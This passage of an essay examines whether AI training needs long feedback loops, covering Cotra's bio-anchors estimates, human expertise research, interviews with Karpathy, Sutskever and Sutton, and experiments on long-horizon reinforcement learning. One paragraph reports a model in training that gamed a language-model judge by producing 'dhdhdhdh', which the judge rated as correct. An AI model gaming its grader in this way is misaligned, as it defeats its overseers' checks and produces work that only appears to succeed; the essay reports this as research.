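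A review of professions by James Shanteau (1992), which Kahneman and Klein summarise, found a similar division: physicists, mathematicians, accountants and test pilots showed expertise, while experienced stockbrokers, intelligence analysts, college admissions officers and people who select staff did poorly. People in the first group often get clear answers to problems they have seen before. People who select staff rarely find out how the applicants they rejected would have done.

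Researchers can learn to run experiments, analyse data and notice errors because they do these things often and can check the results. With a supervisor's help, a new researcher can probably also learn to recognise problems that an expert would reject at once. After that, scientists' papers give little evidence that scientists get better at choosing problems that lead to influential work.

Managers can learn work that recurs every week or month, such as pricing and buying stock. Second shops survive longer than first ones, which suggests that shopkeepers do learn it. But Sterman's players missed an important lesson in routine work when their orders took weeks to arrive. Managers have more trouble learning to choose staff, even though they do it often, because they see the results late and only for the people they hired.

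In strategy, people improve most clearly at short-term forecasting and possibly at repeated acquisitions of similar companies. The evidence doesn't show that people learn from experience which long-term strategy will work in a new situation. Some may judge such strategies well because they know a lot about the industry, just as the nuclear specialists knew a lot about weapons programmes. They could have gained that knowledge from books and colleagues without seeing any strategy of their own through to the end.

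The evidence is much stronger for scientists than for chief executives. By the earlier calculation, detecting an improvement from a 30% to a 35% chance of success takes about 1,370 early projects and as many late ones. Thousands of scientific careers contain enough papers to detect an improvement of that size. No study could include nearly that many chief executives who have run two companies, so they may be learning something that nobody has been able to measure.

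## The argument from human learners to artificial ones

People get better at some parts of slow work, such as running experiments and making short-term forecasts, although they see few final results. If a machine could learn in the same way, it would need much less experience than the length of the work suggests. The argument that it could has five premises:

1. People become skilled at work whose results take years.
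2. They see too few final results to have learned the skill from those alone.
3. So they learned most of it from early feedback.
4. People can give an artificial learner early feedback that is just as good.
5. The lessons that only final results can teach do not dominate the cost of training it.

Therefore the effective horizon of such work is far shorter than its nominal horizon.

The first premise holds only for some parts of slow jobs. The second is the safest, because it takes 2,740 projects to distinguish a method that succeeds 35% of the time from one that succeeds 30% of the time by final results alone, and a person can complete only six in a career. Whether the fifth holds depends on how many lessons can be learned only from final results. Most of the disagreement is about whether people owe their skill to early feedback, and whether a machine could learn as much from it.

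### Skill that doesn't come from feedback

A researcher who can't have learned her skill from final results didn't necessarily learn it from early feedback. She may have inherited some of it, read some of it in books and worked out the rest by reasoning.

The fact that people also learn from instruction and reasoning does little to weaken the argument. Before a student has done any work, her supervisor may tell her to run a pilot. This advice isn't feedback, but he can give it to a machine too. The 72 dissertations it took to learn that lesson are already finished, so the machine doesn't need to repeat them. A machine that learned only from books would still miss whatever nobody has written down, as the laser builders did.

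Inherited ability is a bigger problem. Suppose the student has to find the right one of 1,024 possible rules for choosing problems, and each month's feedback answers one yes-or-no question about it. If she has no idea where to start, she needs ten months, because ten answers can distinguish 2¹⁰ rules. If her instincts rule out all but eight, she needs only three. An observer would see her learn the rule from three months of feedback, but she inherited seven-tenths of the information. A machine without those instincts would need the full ten months.

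In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI (Fortune, 2025), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that animals are born with a great deal built in (*Andrej Karpathy*). A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth, so it can't have learned to run by trial and error. He thinks much of what looks like learning in animals is the brain maturing. In his view, people use reinforcement learning for simple movements but hardly at all for solving problems.

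Running may be a poor guide to research, because animals have needed to run for hundreds of millions of years, while people have done research only recently. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, OpenAI's former chief scientist makes a similar point. Sutskever thinks evolution may explain why people see and move so well, and why a teenager whose vision is already excellent can learn to drive in about ten hours. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and their distant ancestors did neither. He infers that people have a better general way of learning, not a complicated store of inherited knowledge.

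Researchers might be able to copy a general way of learning, but they would first have to find it. Cotra's case for long horizons is about how hard finding it could be.

### Learning to learn

Cotra starts from the observation that machines in 2020 needed far more practice than people. A professional player of the strategy game StarCraft trains for a few years, while the program AlphaStar had 400,000 subjective years of play. The language model GPT-3 had the equivalent of 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts a network's parameters by the same simple rule for every example, whereas a person can reason about what a particular mistake means. Decades of use had not made gradient descent dramatically more efficient, so Cotra doubts that researchers can design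 a method by hand that learns as efficiently as people do.

She therefore expects a transformative AI to need meta-learning, which is training that produces a learner able to acquire new skills quickly by its own internal process. Her best guess is that natural selection did this for animals by favouring good learners over hundreds of millions of generations. Each generation lasted months or years, so she starts by assuming that it could take about as much experience to tell which of two similar models is the better learner. Her argument is about how much experience each comparison needs, and she isn't claiming that training must repeat all the computation of evolution.

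A generation is a poor measure of the effective horizon, though. Suppose a slightly better way of learning raises an animal's chance of surviving to breed from 50% to 51%. By the formula for comparing success rates, detecting the difference would take about 39,000 animals with the improvement and 39,000 without it. If each lives for a year, that is nearly 80,000 years of experience. A researcher can test learning more directly. Suppose one program takes ten hours on average to master an unfamiliar game and another takes nine, with a standard deviation of three hours. About 141 games for each program would show which learns faster, and all the games together would take less than four months of experience.

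The researcher's test is useful only if programs that learn games quickly also learn slow professions well. A program could master any game in an afternoon and still spend two years on a project it should have abandoned after one. Cotra's argument is strongest for abilities like judging when to give up, because nobody has a short test for them.

Some meta-learning has already come from very short lessons. Language models trained to predict the next word also become able to pick up a new task from examples in their prompt, without any change to their parameters. Patel points out that this ability arises spontaneously. Cotra knew that GPT-3 had it, but thought it covered only tasks that would take a person less than a minute. Karpathy compares the prompt to working memory, and complained in 2025 that you couldn't tell a model something and expect it to remember. Short lessons can produce a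 quick learner, but that doesn't show they can produce one that keeps learning for years.

### What genomes and aeroplanes suggest

Cotra also gives a reason to think there is relatively little to learn over long periods. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, and any long-term abilities that people inherit must fit in it. Her central estimate for a transformative network is 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, 400,000 times the number of bytes in the genome. If training had to set only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, the computation estimated by her formula would fall by a factor of about 30,000, with everything else the same.

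She doubts that researchers could soon design such a compact network. They don't know how the genome's instructions produce a brain, and if so few parameters could do so much, researchers would probably already be using such networks to save money. She finds it more plausible that the genome limits how many long lessons an ordinary network needs. But in that case, a program that learned video games as quickly as a person should have cost only two or three million dollars to train, and as of 2020 nobody had produced one.

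Short instructions can also be hard to find. A ten-digit PIN takes up a few bytes, but someone guessing it would need about five billion tries on average.

The slow evolution of an ability is only weak evidence that it will take long to build. Natural selection refined birds' control of their flight over millions of years, but anyone who concluded from this in 1900 that engineers faced a very long search would have been wrong, because the Wright brothers flew in 1903. However, the Wrights could test a wing in a wind tunnel within minutes, and Cotra worries that there may be no similarly quick test for learning that takes years. She also cites a brief comparison in which human technologies cost roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times more to make than their natural counterparts.

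### Ways to shorten the lessons

Cotra lists several ways to use short training episodes to prepare a machine for tasks with slow results. The most familiar is to have people judge its actions straight away. She compares this with how small children learn. They mostly want adults' immediate approval, and adults approve of homework and tooth-brushing, whose benefits come much later, so children can form far-sighted habits without thinking ahead. If judging is simpler than acting, people wouldn't have to judge every action, because a small network could learn to predict their approval and then grade a large one. By Cotra's formula, a network with a hundredth of the parameters needs about a fortieth of the training examples.

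The comparison with children supports the argument only where the adults are right. Dentists know that brushing prevents decay, but a supervisor may be wrong about which research problems will succeed. A child can also get the same approval without brushing, by wetting the toothbrush before going to bed.

A machine could also build long decisions out of short steps of reasoning. Someone who sells her company can explain that she has no ideas for attracting users, so the company isn't worth more than the offer, so the offer is good. A machine could learn to take such steps well, combine many of them slowly, and then learn to reach the same conclusions directly. What it learns on short tasks might also carry over to long ones. Cotra expects that a large enough program trained on arithmetic would eventually add numbers much longer than any it had practised on.

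Some jobs consist partly of short episodes. A venture capitalist studies a company and decides within days or weeks whether to invest, although she may wait years to learn whether she was right. Cotra points out that a machine in her position wouldn't have to run while it waited. If the student takes a month to choose a problem and other people do the research, each project takes one month of the learner's experience. The comparison that took 13,700 years of experience would then take 2,740 months, or about 228 years. But someone would still have to carry out 2,740 projects or find records of that many.

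Cotra expected these methods to need a lot of groundwork. She thought they were more likely to bring the effective horizon down to a few minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

### Learning from few examples

An artificial learner could get feedback as good as a person's and still learn less from it. Sutskever told Patel that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", which he considers the most fundamental problem. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and the other does very well after 100 hours. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks the models are like the first student.

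The AI Futures Project essay similarly argues that people have an advantage over machines on long tasks because evolution gave them a head start and they need few examples. A company could have a machine play many video games, but a billion games of ten hours each would take ten billion hours.

In Cotra's formula, however, needing more examples increases the number of horizons, K·P^α, and leaves the effective horizon, H, unchanged. Suppose a person can learn to judge research proposals from 100 one-week exercises with a good supervisor, and a machine needs 100,000. The person needs about two years of experience and the machine about 1,900. That is a long time, but much less than the 13,700 years needed for a single comparison by final results. No supervisor could mark 100,000 exercises, so a program would have to do most of the marking.

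A company could accept an inefficient learner and pay for a huge number of short lessons. Or it could try to train a learner as efficient as a person, but if Cotra is right about meta-learning, that training may require long lessons. The example of human learners doesn't show that a company can avoid both the huge number of lessons and the long ones.

### Who judges the work along the way

In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel asked Sutton, the co-inventor of the temporal-difference rule, how a machine could learn to build a start-up that pays off only after ten years. Sutton answered that the same rule would work. A founder who makes progress becomes more confident of success, and this added confidence rewards the steps she has just taken, as capturing a piece rewards a chess player's last move.

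But the founder first needs an accurate value estimate. A chess program can estimate what a captured piece is worth by playing millions of games, while a founder may see only one company through to the end.

Sutskever thinks evolution supplies part of the answer. He describes a man who lost his emotions through brain damage, took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. From this he suggests that emotions shape people's value estimates in a way that evolution has fixed. He thinks emotions still work well in a world so different from the one they evolved in because they are fairly simple. The man resembles Damasio's patients, whose bad decisions may have had causes other than a loss of emotion. Even if Sutskever is right, a simple feeling of doing badly is more useful to a learner driver, who can see the car drifting, than to a student choosing a dissertation topic.

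Sutskever also says that a machine without a value estimate can do anything it could do with one, only more slowly. The student comparing two methods, for example, would need thousands of years without an estimate, instead of two or three.

Karpathy describes how machines learn from final results alone. A program tries a mathematics problem a hundred times, and three attempts reach the right answer. Training then makes every step in those three attempts more likely, including the wrong turns. He calls this "sucking supervision through a straw". At that success rate, finding out whether an attempt worked gives about a fifth of a bit of information on average. A person who solves a problem, by contrast, reviews her work and decides which parts she did well.

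Karpathy is therefore less opposed to the argument than he first appears. A person who reviews her own work produces intermediate feedback, whether or not she learns from it by reinforcement. His doubts count more against the claim that a machine can get equally good feedback. Partial solutions are hard to grade automatically, so laboratories try using a language model as the judge, but the program in training learns to produce bad solutions that the judge scores highly. He told Patel about one program whose scores suddenly became perfect. Its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". The judge had not been trained on such text and rated it as certainly correct. The laboratory could train the judge to reject that string, but the program might then produce another that the judge would accept. Karpathy thought a judge might work for 10 or 20 steps of this training, but not for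 100 or 1,000.

A model may also gain little from reviewing its own work repeatedly because, according to Karpathy, if you ask a model ten times for its thoughts on a chapter, you get nearly the same thoughts each time. If the errors in ten reviews have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, the average of the ten is only about as accurate as 1.1 independent reviews. People can avoid this repetition by talking to someone who thinks differently.

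### Learning on the job

Sutton doubts that a machine can learn a job from people's examples and approval. He told Patel that language models learn what a person would say in a situation rather than what would happen next. He also rejects the idea that children learn mainly by imitation. He argues that babies try things and see what happens, and that squirrels learn about the world without going to school.

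Patel replied with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that hunting a seal in the Arctic and preparing it safely takes more steps than anyone could work out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed but called copying a small addition to trial and error. That may be true for animals, but copying matters a great deal for slow skills, because one lifetime isn't long enough to learn them by trial and error alone.

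Sutton and Sutskever both think people have to learn much of a job while doing it. A new employee learns what her clients want and how her company works, and nobody could have taught her all of that in advance. Sutskever imagines releasing an AI like a very bright fifteen-year-old, who knows little but can quickly learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Such a learner could get early feedback from colleagues and customers, as people do. Sutton warns that today's networks are badly suited to learning on the job, because training them on something new often makes them worse at what they were trained on before.

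A machine would have one clear advantage over a child, because a company can copy a trained machine, while every child has to start learning from the beginning. The company could also run 2,740 copies at once, each on its own five-year project, and have all the results in five years. This would save time but not reduce the experience used, which would still total 13,700 years.

### Whether researchers need practice on long projects

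The AI Futures Project essay argues that people don't learn to carry out twenty-year projects as a single skill. Its example is Mark Zuckerberg, who built Facebook in stages, by programming, raising money and hiring. He also needed what the essay calls meta-skills, such as learning new skills and knowing which to use. If people learn this way, a learner might need more new skills to progress from one-second tasks to one-day tasks than from one-year tasks to 100,000-year tasks. This is a conjecture based on one famous success, and the essay offers no measurements to support it.

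Other people interested in AI forecasting think good researchers have usually finished several projects of similar length before. Students who have written only short essays often struggle with their first long one. The reply is that people can take on a bigger task than any they have done and learn as they go.

Both sides could be right, because a few long projects can teach someone about common problems but probably not rare ones. If 80% of long projects run out of time for writing up, someone who finishes three has a 99% chance of running out at least once. If a rival publishes first in 5% of projects, she has only a 14% chance of that happening to her. She would learn to leave time for writing but would probably have to hear about rivals from someone else.

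Scientists' citation records don't settle the dispute, because supervisors usually help with the first papers. But even if people need three five-year projects to learn, that is only 15 years of experience, far less than AlphaStar spent learning one game. The cost of training a machine depends on whether it would also need about three projects or hundreds of thousands.

### Which steps of the argument survive

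People see too few final results to learn slow work from those alone, but this doesn't show that they learned it from early feedback, because they also inherit abilities and knowledge. Still, people who already have human abilities, and can draw on what others have learned, do improve at many parts of slow work through early feedback, so the effective horizon of those parts is much shorter for them than the nominal one. This doesn't show that short lessons could produce such a learner in the first place.

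The premise that a machine can get feedback as good as a student's holds for work that someone can judge early and correctly. A supervisor can tell either of them that an experiment lacks a control. But a supervisor who doesn't know which problems are worth choosing can't teach that to a student or a machine. The machine also has to learn about as much from each comment as the student does, or its owner has to pay for many more comments.

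A language model gets a head start by learning from text written by people who had the abilities humans inherit. Karpathy calls this training "crappy evolution", a practical substitute for the process that gave animals their built-in abilities. If the substitute is good enough, the inherited part of human skill is a smaller obstacle than Cotra's argument suggests. Sutskever told Patel that a model could learn something like people's emotional sense of value from text, but that this isn't certain.

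## Estimating the effective horizon when lessons come at many timescales

A doctoral student learns within minutes that she has mislabelled a sample, but takes five years to learn whether she chose a good problem. A machine that learned her whole job would need both kinds of lesson. The cost of training it would depend on how long the lessons take on average, so slow lessons could account for most of that cost even if they were rare.

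### One slow lesson among many fast ones

Cotra imagines a program that controls a body with many complicated moving parts. It earns a reward if it moves left for 10,000 time steps, and nothing otherwise. Learning how to move takes a great many lessons, but each is short. Learning which way to go has a horizon of 10,000 steps, but the answer ("keep going left") is so simple that a few lessons might be enough. If the program needs N fast lessons and M slow ones, the effective horizon of the whole task might be about:

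(N × 1 + M × 10,000) ÷ (N + M)

With a million fast lessons, the average is about 1.1 steps if there are ten slow lessons, about 2 if there are a hundred, and 100 if there are 10,000. Slow lessons take up most of the training once there is more than one for every 10,000 fast ones.

Cotra gives the real example of OpenAI's program for the strategy game Dota 2. By her account, a game lasts about 20 minutes, but the program had a horizon of only about two minutes and still beat people. It was so good at fast combat that it could win with mediocre strategy, so it may have needed fewer long lessons than short ones. Short-term skill can't make up for weak strategy in every task, though. For example, excellent laboratory technique won't rescue a dissertation on a question nobody cares about.

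A simple rule, like a PIN, can take many tries to find. A program that picked each step's direction at random would practically never go left 10,000 times in a row and get the reward. "Avoid fashionable problems" is a short rule too, but showing that it works could take the 2,740 finished projects calculated earlier. If each project takes 10,000 hours and the student's other skills need a million one-hour lessons, those projects raise the average length of a lesson from 1 hour to about 28. Cotra says it is unclear how well her example represents real training, because researchers can't easily tell how much of a program's capacity goes to each skill.

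### Three views of the mixture

Cotra describes three views of how lessons might be spread over timescales. On one view, short lessons account for almost all the training, because a program that learns to predict text builds up concepts it can use for many other skills and then needs very little extra training to learn those skills.

On the opposite view, long lessons account for most of the average lesson length, because the machine has to spend perhaps 1% or 10% of its lessons on long-term abilities, above all on learning complex new skills over months or years. If 1% of its lessons last five years, the average lesson lasts at least 18 days, however short the others are.

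The AI Futures Project essay gives a rough guess at the current mixture: perhaps 90% of an AI's training is predicting the next fragment of text (roughly a word), 9% is simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% is everything else. If these lessons last a third of a second, ten minutes and ten hours respectively, the average lesson lasts about seven minutes, and the longest 1% of lessons take up 87% of the experience.

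The third view is that lessons become steadily rarer as they get longer, because what a machine learns on short tasks partly carries over to longer ones. Cotra first favoured the view that long lessons dominate, but became very uncertain. She thinks different intuitions about the mix of short and long lessons explain much of why the people she spoke to disagreed about when transformative AI would arrive.

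### When lessons become rarer as they get longer

To put numbers on the third view, take ten timescales, each ten times longer than the last, from one second to a billion seconds (32 years). A share q of all lessons lasts one second. The same share of the remaining lessons lasts ten seconds, and so on, until the longest timescale takes whatever is left. If q is 0.8, then 80% of lessons last one second, 16% last ten seconds and 3.2% last a hundred. The average length in seconds is:

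q × (1 + r + r² + … + r⁸) + r⁹, where r = 10 × (1 − q)

When q is 0.8, r is 2 and the average is 0.8 × 511 + 512, or about 921 seconds. Cotra gives the results for q = 0.2 and q = 0.8, and the other two rows follow from the same formula.

| q | Average lesson | Share of lessons that last 32 years | Share of all experience spent on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.4 years | 13% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 25 days | 1 in 512 | 89% |
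| 0.8 | 15 minutes | 1 in 2 million | 56% |
| 0.9 | 9 seconds | 1 in a billion | 11% |

The results differ so much because r depends on how fast lessons get longer relative to how fast they get rarer. With q at 0.8, each timescale has a fifth as many lessons as the one before, but they last ten times as long, so each takes twice as much experience and the slowest lessons take the most. With q at 0.9, each timescale has a tenth as many lessons, which exactly offsets their greater length, so all ten timescales take about the same amount of experience. Above 0.9, lessons get rarer faster than they get longer, so the fast ones take up most of the experience. At 0.95, the average lesson lasts less than two seconds.

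Nobody has measured q, and changing it from 0.8 to 0.9 shortens the average a hundredfold. It may also vary with timescale. People can check an hour's work more easily than a decade's, so short lessons may prepare a machine well for a day's work but badly for a career. If q is 0.9 for lessons of up to about a day and 0.5 for longer ones, the average is about two and a half minutes, 16 times as long as with 0.9 throughout, even though only one lesson in a million lasts longer than about a day.

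A large network needs so many lessons in total that even rare kinds can be numerous. By Cotra's formula, a network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs about 650 trillion lessons. If q is 0.8, about 330 million of them take 32 years each. If q is 0.9, about 650,000 still do.

No company could provide that many in real time. Cotra suggests running the program much faster than a person thinks, so that it experiences several years in a few hours. Copies of it could compete and cooperate in a simulated world, or it could spend those years trying to prove a theorem and then have a person judge the result. This would work better for theorems than for business strategy, because running the program faster doesn't affect whether a proof is valid, while a business strategy would have to be tested on simulated customers, who may not behave like real ones.

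### A career measured in hours

The same kind of average gives a rough figure for a person. Suppose a researcher works 2,000 hours a year for thirty years, judges her own work once an hour and finishes six projects of 10,000 hours each:

(60,000 × 1 + 6 × 10,000) ÷ 60,006 ≈ 2 hours

The nominal horizon of her projects is 5,000 times as long. (The calculation counts her hours twice, because she gets the judgements and the results from the same 60,000 hours of work. Counting them once would give an average of one hour.)

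This assumes that every lesson counts equally and that six results are enough. Six may be enough for her only because she has already learned from her supervisor and textbooks what thousands of other projects found. A learner that needed 600 results alongside the same hourly judgements would have an average of 100 hours.

It also assumes that her hourly judgements are accurate. If she is biased toward fashionable problems, only the six results can correct her, and six is far too few. Including her accurate judgements of her pipetting in the average would then hide the fact that she can't learn to choose problems well.

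A lesson may take many judgements to learn, even if each one is accurate. In the earlier example, the student needed about 126 appraisals to distinguish between two ways of finding problems. If every lesson took 126 hourly judgements, a career would contain about 480 lessons, each lasting about three working weeks. Two hours is therefore better understood as the average wait for feedback than as an estimate of the effective horizon. If the judgements are right, the effective horizon would be closer to three weeks, which is still far shorter than five years.

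### Dividing a real job into lessons

To replace these invented numbers, someone would have to list the skills in a real job and find out how many lessons each skill requires and how long those lessons take. Villalobos, a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* that much of the feedback in learning to run a company probably comes early. Villalobos also says that researchers don't know how to divide such a job into shorter tasks, or how much each task matters.

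Researchers could instead train networks of different sizes on a task and measure how much experience they need. Villalobos points out that this takes a lot of careful tuning, that even OpenAI has made mistakes in such experiments, and that probably only a handful of organisations could do it well. The amount of experience needed also depends on the training method, because practising on easier or shorter tasks first can reduce the number of long lessons a network needs.

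Hilton and colleagues found that a network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on a one-on-one version of Dota 2 as on labelling digits with immediate rewards. They consider a longer horizon a plausible explanation, but the two tasks differ in many other ways. They also suspect that the horizon grows during training, as the program masters skills with quick feedback and moves on to those with slower feedback. If so, measurements from early in training would underestimate the horizon.

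Villalobos suggests estimating the horizon of each training phase separately, though he had not tested this approach. A language model first learns to predict one fragment of text at a time, then learns from people's ratings of its answers, and the second phase probably has a longer horizon. He leans towards shorter horizons because researchers have already turned several long tasks into short learning problems, but he calls his evidence weak.

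### The 2020 estimates and what became of them

Cotra had no way to measure the mixture, so she divided her probability among three bands. The table gives her median estimates of the computation needed to train a transformative AI with 2020 methods. The weights come from Epoch AI, whose medians for the short and long bands, given earlier, differ slightly from hers.

| Band | Median horizon | Operations needed | Weight |
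|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 15% |
| Medium | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long | 1 year | 10³⁸ | 20% |

Most of the remaining weight went to estimates based on evolution, the genome and a human lifetime. The estimates, together with forecasts of spending, prices and better training methods, gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI.

Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. One reason was that short lessons now seemed more likely to be enough. She had come to think that an AI could transform the world by speeding up AI research, without learning new skills as efficiently as a person. The first transformative systems might therefore not need to learn how to learn, although she had seen little evidence that this took less compute than she had thought.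 Programming also suits short lessons, because most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in its code, while a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimenting behind it.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review of Cotra's report on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander judges that by 2026 forecasts centred on the 2050s looked far too late. He attributes most of the error to training methods improving faster than Cotra expected. She had expected better methods to reduce the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 1.3 a year, but the factor was about 3. Including growth in computing power, the effective computation available for training grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6.

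Alexander argues that using only a horizon of hours to days would barely change Cotra's forecast, because a brain-sized network with that horizon needs about as much computation as the average of all Cotra's estimates. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that a method isn't sound just because its extreme estimates cancel out. Its example is an economist whose growth forecast allows for both the return of Christ and the arrival of helpful aliens. Even if the two cancelled out, nobody would trust the rest of the forecast.

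The horizon affects how much computation training needs more than it affects when that computation becomes available. Cotra's median estimates for short and long horizons differ by a factor of ten million. At the growth she expected, the available computation would take about thirteen years to increase that much, and at the actual rate it would take about seven. Faster growth therefore nearly halved the delay that a long horizon would cause, but it didn't reduce the computation that training would need.

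Alexander also thinks a horizon of years is unlikely. He rules out the short band because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without being generally intelligent. But he relies on METR's measurements, which concern the length of tasks, not of lessons. Those measurements also vary widely with the kind of work, with horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026, AI systems would succeed half the time at software tasks that take people years, provided the work was easy to check and needed few new ideas. For 90% reliability, it forecast a horizon of only hours or days.

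Alexander argues against assuming a horizon of years, because people can divide most long projects into shorter ones. He suspects that the average employee of an AI laboratory stays less than a year. If so, successive employees can do valuable work without any of them planning more than a year ahead. But someone still has to know which short project should come next. In the simulated organisations described earlier, newcomers without that knowledge often wasted their predecessors' good moves.

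Nobody had tested Cotra's short band by the time GPT-5 appeared in 2025. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* repeats an estimate, attributed to Epoch AI, that training GPT-5 took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. If training methods had tripled in efficiency every year for five years, the same training would have taken about 10²⁸ operations with 2020 methods, roughly 1/800 of Cotra's median for short lessons.

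## Artificial learners given early feedback

Researchers can give identical copies of a language model short and long versions of the same project to see how the extra length affects learning, which is impossible with students because no two are identical. Researchers can also give a model the kinds of early feedback a student gets, such as subgoals or a supervisor's criticisms, and measure how much the model improves.

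### The same puzzle with more steps

*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes models trained by reinforcement learning on puzzles such as Sudoku and Rush Hour, a sliding-block game. The versions of each puzzle had the same rules and required the same reasoning, and differed only in the number of moves. Training became severely unstable on the longer versions. According to WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a third-party summary of the study, performance could improve for a while and then suddenly collapse.

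According to the study, the problems are exploration and credit assignment. Suppose a beginner picks the right move half the time. It will solve a ten-move puzzle about once in a thousand tries and a twenty-move puzzle about once in a million, so on long puzzles it almost never gets a reward to learn from. And if it makes 49 good moves and then a fatal one, training discourages all 50.

The researchers shortened the path in two ways. They let the model make several moves in one turn, so that filling 30 cells three at a time takes ten decisions, and they divided puzzles into subgoals. In Sudoku, a subgoal could be completing one 3×3 block. Both changes made training more stable and improved the results, and the same approach worked on web navigation. According to labindex, another summary, training eventually collapsed when the researchers lengthened the path again, which supports the idea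 that length itself caused the instability.

Models trained on shorter paths could also solve longer puzzles than any they had practised on. WisPaper reports that a model trained on Sudokus with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve some with 45. If every cell is equally hard, a small gain in accuracy per cell matters much more in a long puzzle:

| Accuracy per cell | 10 empty cells | 30 empty cells | 45 empty cells |
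|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% solved | 21% solved | 10% solved |
| 99% | 90% solved | 74% solved | 64% solved |

A model can therefore get better at long puzzles by practising short ones, if the long ones need the same skills. WisPaper also reports that the models struggled with puzzles that needed a technique they had not seen in training. A dissertation is more like those puzzles than like a longer pilot study, because the student also has to choose the problem. A Sudoku block is also an unusually good milestone, because a program can check it against the only correct solution.

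### When short practice isn't enough

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) reports much weaker transfer in a small model that learned from correct examples instead of rewards. After training on four-step tasks, it completed all the four-step tasks, 25% of the eight-step tasks and none of the sixteen-step ones.

The model was still accurate on the kind of step it had learned. After the fourth step of eight-step tasks, however, it chose correctly only 69% of the time, even when all the earlier steps had been correct. At that rate, it would have a 22% chance of completing the last four steps, close to the 25% observed. Work also accumulated as the tasks went on, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the accumulated work.

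Practising only on short tasks can also teach a model to stop too soon. In *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), agents that used websites learned quickly when limited to five steps, but got worse with more training. They also often quit early when given more time. Agents with a higher step limit learned more slowly and less steadily, but did better on complicated sites that they had to explore. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) similarly found that a limit of 50 steps helped on tasks involving several apps but made training unstable on another set of tasks.

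Some developers lengthen training tasks gradually, much as a student writes an essay before a dissertation. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in stages, each with a longer time limit than the last.

Early feedback may also be less necessary than these results suggest. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that models can learn long interactive tasks from the final result alone, and that their apparent limits come from faults in common training methods. But a program can check those tasks as soon as they end, so a developer can repeat them thousands of times, which is impossible with a five-year project.

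### A value for every step

A learned value estimate could help identify which of a model's steps were useful, but many language models are trained without one. For example, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average.

Suppose success scores 1 and failure scores 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, so the average score is 0.25. If we leave out a rescaling step, every action in a successful attempt gets a credit of 0.75 and every action in a failed one gets −0.25. In a failed attempt, a clever first action that raised the chance of success from 25% to 60% therefore gets the same −0.25 as the blunder that then reduced it to zero.

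| | Credit for the clever action | Credit for the blunder |
|---|---|---|
| Group average | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Accurate value estimate | +0.35 | −0.60 |

A learner using the value estimate learns the right lesson about both actions after one failure, whereas one using the group average would need many more attempts to tell them apart. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) explains that the same action can lead to different final results because of what happens later, and that this variation can grow exponentially with the length of the task. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, agrees that a single final score doesn't show which decision mattered, but says that the variation follows no universal rule based on length alone.

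Learned values can also fail on long tasks. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) found that standard methods for learning from recorded experience failed on complex long tasks even with a billion recorded steps. They got better results by updating each value from several steps ahead and by dividing the work into levels, as hierarchical learners do. The standard methods probably failed partly because the temporal-difference rule bases each value on the next one, so errors pass back along with value. In a task of 1,000 steps, an error at the end passes through about 1,000 updates to reach the start, or 20 if each value is updated from 50 steps ahead.

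A machine given a billion steps of experience can still fail to learn good values for a long task, even when the task has clear results, as it did in these experiments. For research, someone has to supply the values in another way.

### Rubrics taken from finished papers

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) tried to give a model criticism of a research plan before anyone carried it out, as a supervisor does for a student. They used a language model to turn published papers into exercises, each with a research goal and a rubric listing ten things a good plan should include.

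One goal was to improve the instructions that language models read before they use software tools. The rubric required the plan to include steps for trying out the tools, exploring many ways of using them and deciding when to stop revising. The goal included some of the rubric's requirements, but the planner had to think of the others.

A copy of the original model, kept fixed during training, graded the plans. Each plan's reward was the share of rubric items it satisfied, with a penalty for plans longer than 750 words. Only the grader could see the rubric. The model was in effect grading itself with an answer key, much as the young finch compares his song with his memory of an adult's.

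The researchers trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 6,872 goals from machine-learning papers. Then 25 experts spent 225 hours comparing the plans the model wrote for 100 new goals before and after this training. The experts had to predict the plans' results instead of waiting for them.

| Which plan is … | Comparisons the trained model won |
|---|---|
| better overall | 70% |
| likely to lead to better results | 73% |
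| more thorough in its tests | 73% |
| clearer to carry out | 44% |
| more feasible | 36% |

The average score rose modestly, from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10, but the plans became harder to carry out. Training on medical papers also improved plans for machine learning by about 15%, as judged by other language models. This suggests that some of what the model learned about planning was general.

In experiments with a smaller model, about half of the gain from reinforcement learning depended on knowledge from the papers. Before training, the model's plans satisfied 12% of the rubric items, as graded by a stronger model. Training it to imitate reference plans reduced this to 3%. Reinforcement learning raised it from 12% to 30% with rubrics, and to 21% with only general advice, such as "no overlooked flaws".

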